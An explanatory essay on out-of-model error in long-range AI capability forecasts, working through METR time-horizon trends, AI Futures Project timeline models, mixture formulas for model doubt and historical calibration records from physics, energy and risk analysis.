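# Out-of-model error in long-range AI forecasts, and how it should affect confidence in scenarios

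## What is out-of-model error?

Out-of-model error is the part of a forecast's error that comes from factors, mechanisms or mistakes that the forecaster's model does not represent. Every model leaves things out, which may do little harm in a forecast of next month. But forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often look years or decades ahead, and AI's growth depends on chip factories, research budgets, governments and, increasingly, AI itself, so the omissions can matter more than anything in the model.

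An invented model illustrates the terms. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. Suppose also that the milestone, such as an AI that can take over a whole software project, corresponds to tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. Reaching 1,000 hours takes ten doublings (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024), which is five years at six months each.

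Forecasters do use models of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed measuring an AI system by its "50% time horizon", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months. The real figures have since overtaken the invented ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

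Nobody knows the right doubling time for the next five years. If it could be anything from four to eight months, the ten doublings take between 3.3 and 6.7 years. That spread is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values of quantities in the model. A range this wide is plausible, since *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The starting point and the milestone are also parameters, though errors in them change the forecast less than one might expect. If AI can manage only half-hour tasks today, the milestone arrives one doubling, or six months, later. If the milestone requires 10,000-hour tasks, it arrives 20 months later.

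### What the range leaves out

Now suppose that a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips two years from today, and the doubling time rises from six months to a year. AI has completed four doublings by then. The other six take six years, so the milestone arrives after eight years, well outside the range of 3.3 to 6.7 years.

AI that speeds up its own development would bring the date forward. If the first doubling takes six months, the central guess, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before because AI does more and more of the research, ten doublings take 39 months. That is slightly earlier than the fast end of the range. Starting at four months gives 26 months. METR estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,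 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If that acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Regulation or a shortage of training data could slow the trend. The milestone may also involve things that task length does not measure. METR (2026) cautioned in January that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. An AI could therefore reach 1,000 hours on the scale and still be unable to run the project. The November update to METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included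 work that calls for judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The forecast's code may also contain a mistake.

Running the model thousands of times does not reveal any of this. The usual tool is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each parameter from its range and calculates the date. The resulting dates form a probability distribution. This is a sensible way to combine several uncertain parameters, but every run uses the same equation, here the number of doublings times the doubling time. That equation has no term for an event such as a war that starts in year two, and extra runs only make the distribution smoother.

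METR's own work has an example of out-of-model error. Its staff fit about 300,000 curves to reproduce their results, mostly to obtain error bars. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty term. METR (2026) reported that month that removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Refitting on reshuffled data could not expose the error because every fit included the same penalty.

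Deliberate checks go further, but they are also limited by the available data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is good evidence that the uncertainty did not distort the estimate much, but it doesn't show whether differences in the human testers' skill did. If stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, the true doubling time could differ, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without further data from METR.

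### Theory, model and calculation

Analysts commonly divide uncertainty into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, calls this division too crude because it omits arithmetic errors and failures of the background theory. The paper instead separates an argument's theory, model and calculations. The theory is the general understanding a field relies on, the model applies it to a particular problem, and the calculations turn the model into a number.

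Two historical cases show the difference between an error in a theory and an error in a model. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from how heat flows out of it. His theory failed because it left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

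Many AI forecasts rest on the theory that capability is one quantity that rises with the computing power used in training. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, extrapolates this way, but in August 2026 it conceded that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that no known scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, a statement like "doubling every six months" partly reflects the choice of scale. That would be a problem for every trend forecast, including those that disagree about the doubling time.

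The AI Futures Project's older timelines model, published with AI 2027, is an example of an error in the model itself, because it left out diminishing returns to software research. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, as though further gains never became harder to find. The AI Futures Project corrected this in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and wrote that it had not realised it was making the assumption. The invented model has a comparable weakness, since it treats every doubling as equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

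The same older model also contained a calculation error. A bug in how it interpolated the speed-up from AI between the present and the full automation of coding made the intermediate values too high. According to the AI Futures Project, the bug explains about half of the gap between the old and new intermediate values, and a more optimistic choice of method explains the other half. The bug and the missing diminishing returns both made the forecast too early, but errors of this kind can also make a forecast too late.

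A model can be wrong in many details and still be useful, so Ord and colleagues ask whether it is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features at the precision needed. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for much of engineering but useless for predicting the orbits of electrons. Similarly, the invented model might be adequate for forecasting whether AI will complete eight-hour tasks within two years, which takes only three doublings, but inadequate for predicting when AI will first be able to run a research laboratory. The model weight, w, is the probability that the model is adequate for the question at hand. The fallback distribution is what the forecaster would expect if the model were inadequate. A final forecast has to combine the model's forecast with the fallback distribution, using w to weight them.

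### Omissions the forecaster can and cannot name

Forecasters knowingly omit some factors because they are hard to model or because the question excludes them. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which deliberately excludes government slowdowns. This omission is legitimate, but it leads to an error when a reader takes a forecasted date as a prediction of what will actually happen.

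A forecaster who can name an omission can try to add it to the model. The AI Futures Project's older model included only human and AI labour as inputs to software progress. The newer one also includes the computing power needed for experiments, and this change alone made the median forecast date for automated coding about a year later. The amount of computing power needed is still uncertain, but this is now uncertainty about a parameter in the model.

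Forecasters can't estimate the effect of a factor nobody has thought of. They can only make an allowance for such factors, based on how often they have turned up before. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes both sorts of adjustment to the group's model: one for "data bottlenecks", a known factor that he expects to delay things a bit, and one for "unknown model limitations and mistakes". More careful modelling can't entirely remove the need for the second adjustment. As Ord and colleagues note, an argument can allow for a flaw in one of its parts, but allowing for a flaw in the whole takes a further argument from outside, which may also be flawed.

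### Terms for forecasts and milestones

Because of these adjustments, one forecaster can have two different forecasts for the same event. In December 2025, Lifland's median from the AI Futures Project's model was late 2030, while Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts for what the model omits, was mid-2032. People do not always make clear which kind they are reporting. The essay *What's this probability you're reporting?* argues that a probability "according to my model" often has no definite meaning. The invented model with its doubling time fixed at six months, for example, contains no probabilities. It gives one date, and any probability has to come from the forecaster's beliefs about the inputs. A commenter on the essay reasonably suggests reading such a number as the probability of the event given that the model is correct.

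A forecast date can be the mode, which is the single most likely date, or the median, by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in the third year from now, 20% in the fourth, 15% in the fifth and 10% in the sixth, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is the fourth year and the median is the sixth. AI forecasts usually have this lopsided shape. One reason, according to the AI Futures Project, is that growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows further into the future, which spreads the later possibilities over many years. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast of December 2025 put a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

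A scenario is a detailed account of one possible course of events, with or without a probability attached. AI 2027 is the best-known example in this field.

Most of the disputed forecasts concern a few milestones. The AI Futures Project has defined these in its updates, including the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the November update by Lifland and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
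| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | An older and somewhat stronger milestone: AI as productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, each working 30 times as fast and in 30 copies |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI |
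| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Takeoff | The period from the automation of coding, or of AI research, to AI far beyond human ability |

### Why a longer horizon makes omissions matter more

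The simplest reason longer forecasts are more prone to out-of-model error is that there is more time for something outside the model to happen. If each year carries an independent 5% chance of an event that breaks the trend, the chance of at least one such event is 23% over five years and 64% over twenty. The 5% is illustrative, but any steady risk accumulates this way.

Longer-range forecasts also extend further beyond their data. In March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a 1,000-hour milestone was more than thirty times the length of the longest task. METR has since added longer tasks. With so little data at that range, assumptions that barely affect a forecast for next year can determine the long-range result. METR gives the example of a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs how much easier or harder each successive doubling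 becomes. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

The AI Futures Project borrows a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The project would not confidently extend the task-length trend for thirty years. It still runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but accepts that reality is more likely to diverge dramatically from the model the longer the extrapolation runs. A simulation that starts in December 2025 and reaches its milestone in 2055 needs the model to stay adequate for thirty years, whereas the invented trend has to hold for only five.

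## How should doubt about a model change its probabilities?

A forecaster can combine a model's output with a fallback distribution by a rule of elementary probability theory. Let X be the event in question, such as an AI company fully automating its coding by 2030. The model is either adequate for this question or not, so X can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, and the probability of X is the sum of the two. The probability that X happens and the model is adequate is the model weight, w, times the chance of X if it is. The probability that X happens and the model is inadequate is 1 − w times the chance of X in that case. In symbols:

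P(X) = w × P(X | model adequate) + (1 − w) × P(X | model not adequate)

The vertical bar means "given that". The model's output estimates only P(X | model adequate). The forecaster has to get both the weight w and P(X | model not adequate) from outside the model, taking the latter from the fallback distribution. Reporting the model's output as the probability of X amounts to setting w to 1. Statisticians call the combined distribution a mixture.

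### Very small probabilities

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be much more likely flawed than sound.

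Both inputs are guesses, and the rate at which journals retract papers suggests that one flaw in a thousand is optimistic. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise inputs. Both guesses would have to be around one in 30,000 for the second term to be as small as the report's own figure.

The paper's real example is a 1999 analysis that was a key part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. It put the chance of the accelerator producing a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Most errors would not lead to a catastrophe, so the risk itself is not 0.3%, but the estimate of two in a billion is of little use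 until somebody has also estimated the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong.

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same point with an election. Alexander imagines that a model from FiveThirtyEight, an election-forecasting site, gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and calls this the internal level of confidence. The external level is what a person should believe after allowing for errors such as a political scientist's confusion, a bug in the program or a staffer attaching the numbers to the wrong candidates. If the model is the only evidence, the external level should be closer to 50%, Alexander's starting point for an election. With a model weight of 99% and a fallback of 50%, the formula gives the incumbent a 99.5% chance of winning, so the chance of losing rises from one in a billion to one in 200. Alexander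 adds in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, and with that as the fallback, the chance of losing is one in 1,000.

The essay also discusses the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator in Europe. Some people online had put the chance of it destroying the world as low as one in 10 to the power of 25, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions countless times without destroying anything. Alexander replies that someone who is 99% sure of the cosmic-ray argument can use it to lower their probability by a factor of a hundred at most. In the formula, the remaining 1% multiplies the probability they would have assigned without the argument, and that term stays the same however small a probability the argument itself gives.

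Doubt does not always raise small probabilities. In a model of a fair lottery with a billion players, one player, Bob, has a one in a billion chance of winning. Someone could have rigged the draw, which would make the model wrong, but Alexander sees no more reason to suspect rigging in favour of Bob than in favour of anyone else. The fallback is therefore also one in a billion, and w makes no difference. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to critics who fear that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, because there is no plausible way for either to do so.

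### Probabilities in the middle range

AI forecasts usually give probabilities between a few per cent and about 95%, rather than one in a billion, and a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the model hardly changes them. If a model gives 80% and the fallback is 20%, putting a weight of 0.999 on the model produces 79.94%. But a model that extrapolates AI progress over many years deserves far more doubt than one in a thousand. The table uses a weight of 0.7, only as an illustration.

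| Model's output | Fallback | Combined forecast (w = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 56% |
| 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 80% | 50% | 71% |
| 2% | 20% | 7.4% |

In the second row, for example, 0.7 times 80% is 56%, 0.3 times 20% is 6%, and the sum is 62%. You can also start at the model's output and move 30% of the way to the fallback. The gap between 80% and 20% is 60 points, and 30% of that is 18 points, which brings 80% down to 62%.

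The same amount of doubt lowers the forecast in the first three rows and more than triples it in the last. Doubt moves a forecast towards the fallback, whether the fallback is higher or lower. So a forecaster who lowers every probability because they distrust AI models is assuming that the fallback is lower than all the models' outputs. That assumption may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

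The formula also shows which inputs matter most. With a model output of 80%, a fallback of 20% and w at 0.7, changing w by 0.1 moves the forecast by 6 points, while changing the fallback by 10 points moves it by 3. A forecaster with no idea what the fallback should be can still say that the forecast lies between 56% and 86%, the results for fallbacks of 0% and 100%.

### Dates

The same reasoning applies when a forecast is a distribution over dates. Suppose a model's forecast for a milestone has a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of 2, and the fallback has a mean of 15 years and a standard deviation of 10. At w = 0.7, the mean of the mixture is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.3 years.

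The spread takes one more step. The law of total variance, which Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, apply to averages of models, splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts. One is the average of the variances within the models, and the other is the variance between the models' means:

- Within: 0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × 10² = 32.8
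- Between: 0.7 × (4 − 7.3)² + 0.3 × (15 − 7.3)² = 25.4

The total variance is 58.2, so the standard deviation is about 7.6 years. Averaging the two standard deviations would give 4.4 years, which is much too low, partly because it ignores the 11-year gap between the two means. That gap accounts for 44% of the variance.

The mixture has a mean of 7.3 years and a standard deviation of 7.6, so one standard deviation below the mean is already in the past. Probabilities by date describe the mixture better, though they depend on the shapes of the two distributions. The next table assumes both are lognormal, a common lopsided shape that rules out negative times and has a long tail of late dates.

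| Milestone arrives within | Model | Fallback | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 3 years | 35% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 years | 76% | 7% | 55% |
| 10 years | 98.5% | 36% | 80% |
| 20 years | over 99.9% | 78% | 93% |

The late tail changes most. The model gives a 1.5% chance that the milestone takes more than ten years, and the mixture gives 20%. The early years lose some probability, but never more than 30% of what the model gave them, because the model still has a weight of 0.7. The median moves from about 3.6 years to 4.5, while the mean moves from 4 to 7.3. A reader who sees only the median could conclude that the doubt made little difference, and one who sees only the mean could conclude that the milestone is no longer close, although under the mixture it is still slightly more likely than not within five years.

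Doubt can also raise the probability of very early arrival. The model gives about a 0.3% chance of arrival in the first year, and this fallback gives almost none. But if the forecaster thinks the model might have failed by leaving out something fast, such as AI speeding up its own development, the fallback should include some early arrivals. A fallback with a 5% chance in the first year would raise the mixture's figure to 1.7%, about five times the model's. That fallback could still have a mean of 15 years, so one can infer little about a fallback's near-term probabilities from its mean.

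Oil price forecasts from 1980 illustrate the arithmetic with real figures. That year, a working group at Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios, and its report focused on one "reference" scenario. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, averaged the ten models' forecasts under that scenario and got about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Governments and companies had meanwhile invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

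Draper then gave weight to all twelve scenarios and added an allowance for each model's own forecasting error, which the working group had not estimated. The total variance was 895. Differences between scenarios contributed roughly 40% of it (354), differences between models 40% (363), and the models' own errors 20% (178). The range of $27 to $51 had reflected only the differences between models.

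Draper writes that $13 was now "by no means out of the question", which is true but generous. The new distribution ran from $14 at its 1st percentile to $187 at its 99th, so the actual price was still just below that range. The mean had also moved further from the actual price, from $39 to $46, because two of the added scenarios involved a collapse in oil production and very high prices. Allowing for more uncertainty made the range more realistic but did not improve the central estimate. One of the twelve scenarios did resemble what happened, but the calculation did not allow for the possibility that none of them would.

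### Could doubt cut either way?

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a model should raise an extremely low estimate, because practically any other value is higher, and should lower an extremely high one. They accept that in arbitrary cases a flawed model is as likely to be too low as too high, so doubt should widen the forecast without moving it. Alexander argues that people should move away from their starting point only as far as the evidence justifies, so weaker evidence should move them less. If a person who is hallucinating reports that an angel gave the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

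One reader of the essay commented that a probability so close to 1 can be far too high but only a billionth too low. Another replied that this depends on the scale, because errors in the odds can be equally large in both directions. The second reader is right about the scale, but equal errors in the odds still change the average probability. If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, and the true odds are equally likely to be a thousand times higher or lower, the average of the two probabilities is about one in two million, or 500 times the estimate. If the estimate is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a tenfold error in either direction gives 98% or 29%, and the average is 63%.

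Symmetrical errors like these push probabilities towards 50%. A forecaster who knows something about the subject may have a different fallback, and doubt about the model should then move the forecast towards that figure. If the model gives 80% and the fallback is 95%, putting a weight of 0.7 on the model produces 84.5%, so doubt makes the forecast more extreme.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, objects to the cruder practice of refusing on principle to give any debatable claim a probability below, say, one in a million. Someone who follows it and is told that a donation might save 10^50 lives has to conclude that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable, even though the one in a million came only from confusion. The practice also breaks the rules of probability. If ten million mutually exclusive possibilities each get one in a million, their probabilities add up to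 ten, when the total can't exceed one. The mixture formula avoids this inconsistency, since the model's probabilities and the fallback's each add up to one and so does their weighted average. It avoids the donation problem only if the forecaster chooses the fallback with some care, and does not use one in a million for everything.

### Doubting the doubt

Any estimate of w is uncertain, and so is any estimate of how uncertain it is. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) apply this regress to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. If the estimated standard deviation may be 10% too high or too low, that 10% may itself be off by 10%, and so on, each layer multiplies the variance by 1.01. The variance grows by only 28% after 25 layers, but it grows without limit as layers are added, as it would with any constant error rate. If the errors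 shrink from layer to layer, the variance levels off. For example, an error rate that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth with each layer leads to 1.23 times the original variance. Taleb and Cirillo accept stopping the regress at some point, as long as analysts choose that point in advance and justify it.

The regress matters much less for the probability of a single event. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the model's weight w should be 0.5 or 0.9 and thinks the two equally likely. With a model output of 80% and a fallback of 20%, these weights give 50% and 74%. Their average is 62%, the same as a weight of 0.7 gives. If the model's output and the fallback stay fixed, further layers of doubt change the result only if they change the average weight. However long the regress continues, the result stays between 20% and 80%. Uncertainty about w still affects how much the forecaster should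 update on new evidence about the model.

Ord and colleagues consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. Suppose that chance is 90%, and that if the argument is wrong, readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. With the remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the total probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

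A related worry is that a forecaster who keeps adding alternative models will end up knowing nothing. Draper considers this in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986 when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The forecast temperature at launch was 31 °F, and no shuttle had flown below 53 °F. Draper compared six statistical models of damage to the seals. The five that included temperature fitted the earlier flights almost equally well but gave different predictions at 31 °F. Averaging all six gave a 90% range of 33% to 100% for the probability that a given joint would be damaged, compared with 50% to 100% in an earlier analysis that used a single model.

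More models could widen the range further, but Draper argues that it would not grow to cover everything from 0 to 100%. Engineers had good reason to think that cold makes rubber seals more likely to fail, and the flight data supported this. An analysis that assumed little more still put the probability at a third or above. Doubt about which plausible model is right does not undermine the knowledge they all share, and here that knowledge was enough to show that the launch was dangerous.

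### Right answers from wrong models

*Bayesian inference* (2024) quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "All models are wrong, but some are useful". The definition of w allows for this, because it requires the model to be adequate rather than correct. An inadequate model can still give the right answer, through luck or because its errors cancel out.

Two safety arguments for particle accelerators needed repair, but their conclusions held. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weak evidence of safety. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate of two in a billion. The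 cosmic-ray argument for the Large Hadron Collider also had a potential flaw, because black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth while those made in the collider might not. The physicists Giddings and Mangano reached the same reassuring conclusion from the survival of dense stars instead.

The formula's second term covers such cases, since P(X | model not adequate) can be close to the model's output. If the most likely fault in an AI forecasting model is that its growth rate is somewhat off, then most of what it implies about the direction of progress would still hold, and a fallback probability of 50% may make more sense than 20%. The formula does not allow a flaw in the argument for X to be treated as an argument against X.

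### Counting a risk twice

Forecasters often adjust for particular risks first and for unknown ones afterwards, and the two adjustments can overlap. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of reaching a milestone but leaves out the possibility of a war that cuts off the supply of chips. The forecaster puts the chance of such a war at 10%, and the chance of reaching the milestone if it happens at 20%. Adding the war to the model lowers its output to 74%. The forecaster then gives that output a weight of 0.7 and a fallback estimate of 20% the remaining 0.3, and gets 57.8%.

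That is too low if the war was one of the reasons for choosing 0.7. In that case, the 30% of doubt already included 10 points for the war, with 20 points for everything else. The correct forecast is 0.7 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.2 × 20% = 62%, the same as before the forecaster named the war. Naming a risk that was already part of the doubt should change the forecast only if the forecaster learns something new about the risk's probability or effect.

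It is easy to count a risk twice when the adjustments are informal. Eli Lifland, for example, makes separate allowances for data bottlenecks and for unknown limitations of the AI Futures Project's model, and these add up correctly only if the second allowance leaves out data bottlenecks. Widening a model's parameter ranges to allow for omissions and then lowering w for the same omissions also counts a risk twice.

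### When a second model helps

A second model reduces the doubt if it could be right where the first is wrong. Suppose two models both give 80%, each has a 30% chance of being inadequate, and their failures are independent. The chance that both are inadequate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the fallback probability is 20% when no model is adequate, the forecast rises from 62% with one model to 74.6% with two.

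Ord and colleagues cite Giddings and Mangano's work as an example of this. Giddings and Mangano first argue that several different physical theories all imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. In case that is wrong, they argue that black holes that did not evaporate probably could not lose their electric charge. They would have to lose it for black holes made by the collider to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are not. In case that is wrong too, they show from the lifetimes of stars that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument has weaknesses, but a disaster would require all three to fail.

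Shared assumptions quickly reduce the benefit. Suppose the two models share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and each also has a 12.5% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each model is still 30% likely to be inadequate, but the chance that both are inadequate rises from 9% to 21%, and the forecast falls from 74.6% to 67%. Ten such models would raise the forecast only to 68%, because the shared assumption would still have a 20% chance of being false.

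Bayesian model averaging, the usual statistical method for combining models, does not solve this. It weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) objects that this assumes one of the candidates is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to a single model, even if every candidate is wrong. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes the same behaviour. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes a defence of the method, that an average can approximate a model outside the set better than any single member can, but acknowledges the tension in assigning probabilities to models known to be false. For a long-range forecast, the simplest remedy is to make the weights on the listed models add up to w instead of 1, and to give the remaining 1 − w to the fallback.

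Even then, the result depends on which models are listed. Dustin and Clarke repeated Draper's Challenger analysis with 24 models instead of six, and the variance rose from 0.047 to 0.116. Most of the increase came from the choice of variables to include. The choice between three standard curves relating those variables to the risk of damage contributed under 2% of the total, so the analysts could safely ignore it.

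Karnofsky proposes a different way to combine models, giving each less weight the more uncertain it is. The simplest version multiplies the models' distributions together, assuming that their errors are uncorrelated. Karnofsky designed the method for judging charitable donations, but applying it to the two date distributions above, treated as normal, shows how much the choice of method matters. The combined distribution has a mean of 4.4 years and a standard deviation of just under 2, which makes it slightly narrower than the model on its own and much narrower than the mixture, whose standard deviation is 7.6.

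Multiplying makes sense for two noisy measurements of the same quantity, because each helps to correct the other. A fallback distribution instead describes what to expect if the model has failed, and the possibility of failure should widen the forecast. Karnofsky would have the forecaster first widen the model's own distribution to allow for missing parameters, which would help. If the model's standard deviation is also 10 years, the method gives a mean of 9.5 years and a standard deviation of 7.1. But the result then depends mostly on how much the forecaster widens the model's distribution, which requires the same judgment as choosing w.

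Weighting models equally is risky when some are near copies of each other. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a work of nuclear physics, gives the example of ten models of which nine are almost identical. An equal average gives 90% of the weight to what is effectively one model. The same work mentions a climate study with about 40 models, where researchers had to measure how strongly the models were correlated in order to set the weights.

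Several AI forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons, so they share its tasks, its estimates of how long those tasks take people and its curve-fitting method. METR's mistaken penalty term, for example, would have affected all of them. Agreement among such forecasts is therefore weak evidence that any of them is adequate. A cruder forecast based on different data, such as AI companies' revenue or the speed at which earlier technologies spread, could do more to reduce the doubt.

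## How often do models fail in ways their authors did not allow for?

The model weight of 0.7 in the earlier examples was only an illustration. A forecaster can choose a better weight by looking at how often similar models and arguments have been wrong. Nobody has a long record of this kind for AI forecasts, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, physics, energy and world politics.

### Mistakes in papers and calculations

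Ord and colleagues collect several error rates to get a rough idea of how often arguments contain flaws. Journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. Some journals get much less scrutiny than others, and a statistical model that corrects for this suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if readers checked them all as closely as the top ones. Honest mistakes accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. These rates are a lower limit on serious flaws, since many go unnoticed or don't lead to a retraction.

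Hospital drug charts show how often people make simple arithmetic errors when the stakes are high. The median study found errors in about 5% of drug administrations, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose, or 1–2% of all administrations. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to be more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation. At that rate, a model with 200 such calculations has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a model with 1,000 has a 63% chance.

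Audits of spreadsheets in real-world use find errors in around 88% of them. The chance that a spreadsheet's main result is badly wrong is lower, because many errors hardly affect it. For example, METR's mistaken penalty term caused an error of up to 20%, which is equivalent to little more than a month of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

All these figures describe how carefully people carry out an analysis. An analyst can copy every number correctly and still leave out a war or a shortage of data, and no audit of the spreadsheet would reveal the omission. Errors shared by a whole field are also hard to count. Biologists, for example, put the number of human chromosomes at 48 instead of 46 for more than thirty years.

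### Surprises in physics

Comparing old estimates with later, better ones catches errors of every kind, including omissions. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) did this for quantities such as the speed of light. It counted how often a new measurement differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation originally reported. If the old error bars had been right, this would have happened about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter's *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999) puts the actual figure between about 10% and 40%, which is five to twenty times as high, even though physicists have precise instruments and well-tested theories.

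Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found a similar pattern in measurements of the masses and lifetimes of particles and of several properties of atomic nuclei. The problem did not seem to lessen with experience. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the true value, but physicists also reported smaller error bars, so the errors stayed just as large relative to the stated uncertainty. The same could happen in AI forecasting, where a better model may give a narrower range that is no more trustworthy than the old one.

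Some forecasters do better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of meteorologists, whose rain probabilities match how often it rains. Meteorologists make many similar forecasts and quickly learn the outcomes.

### Energy and population forecasts

Shlyakhter applied the same test to the United Nations' 1972 projections of population in 164 countries in 1985, and to the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook* projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each edition of the *Outlook* covered about 180 categories of energy production and use. Both sets of forecasts gave low, central and high estimates, but the energy projections came without a stated probability that the true value would fall between the low and high ones. Shlyakhter assumed 68%, the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of the mean. This is lenient, because a higher figure would make the forecasters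 look even more overconfident.

In both sets, large errors were far more common than a normal distribution implies. The 1987 energy projections were somewhat more accurate than those of 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside the ranges about as often. Forecasts for broad sectors of the economy were no more reliable than those for narrow ones.

Shlyakhter's method for widening a forecast to match this record has four steps:

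1. Divide each past error by the standard deviation the forecaster stated. An error of 20 with a stated standard deviation of 10 becomes 2.
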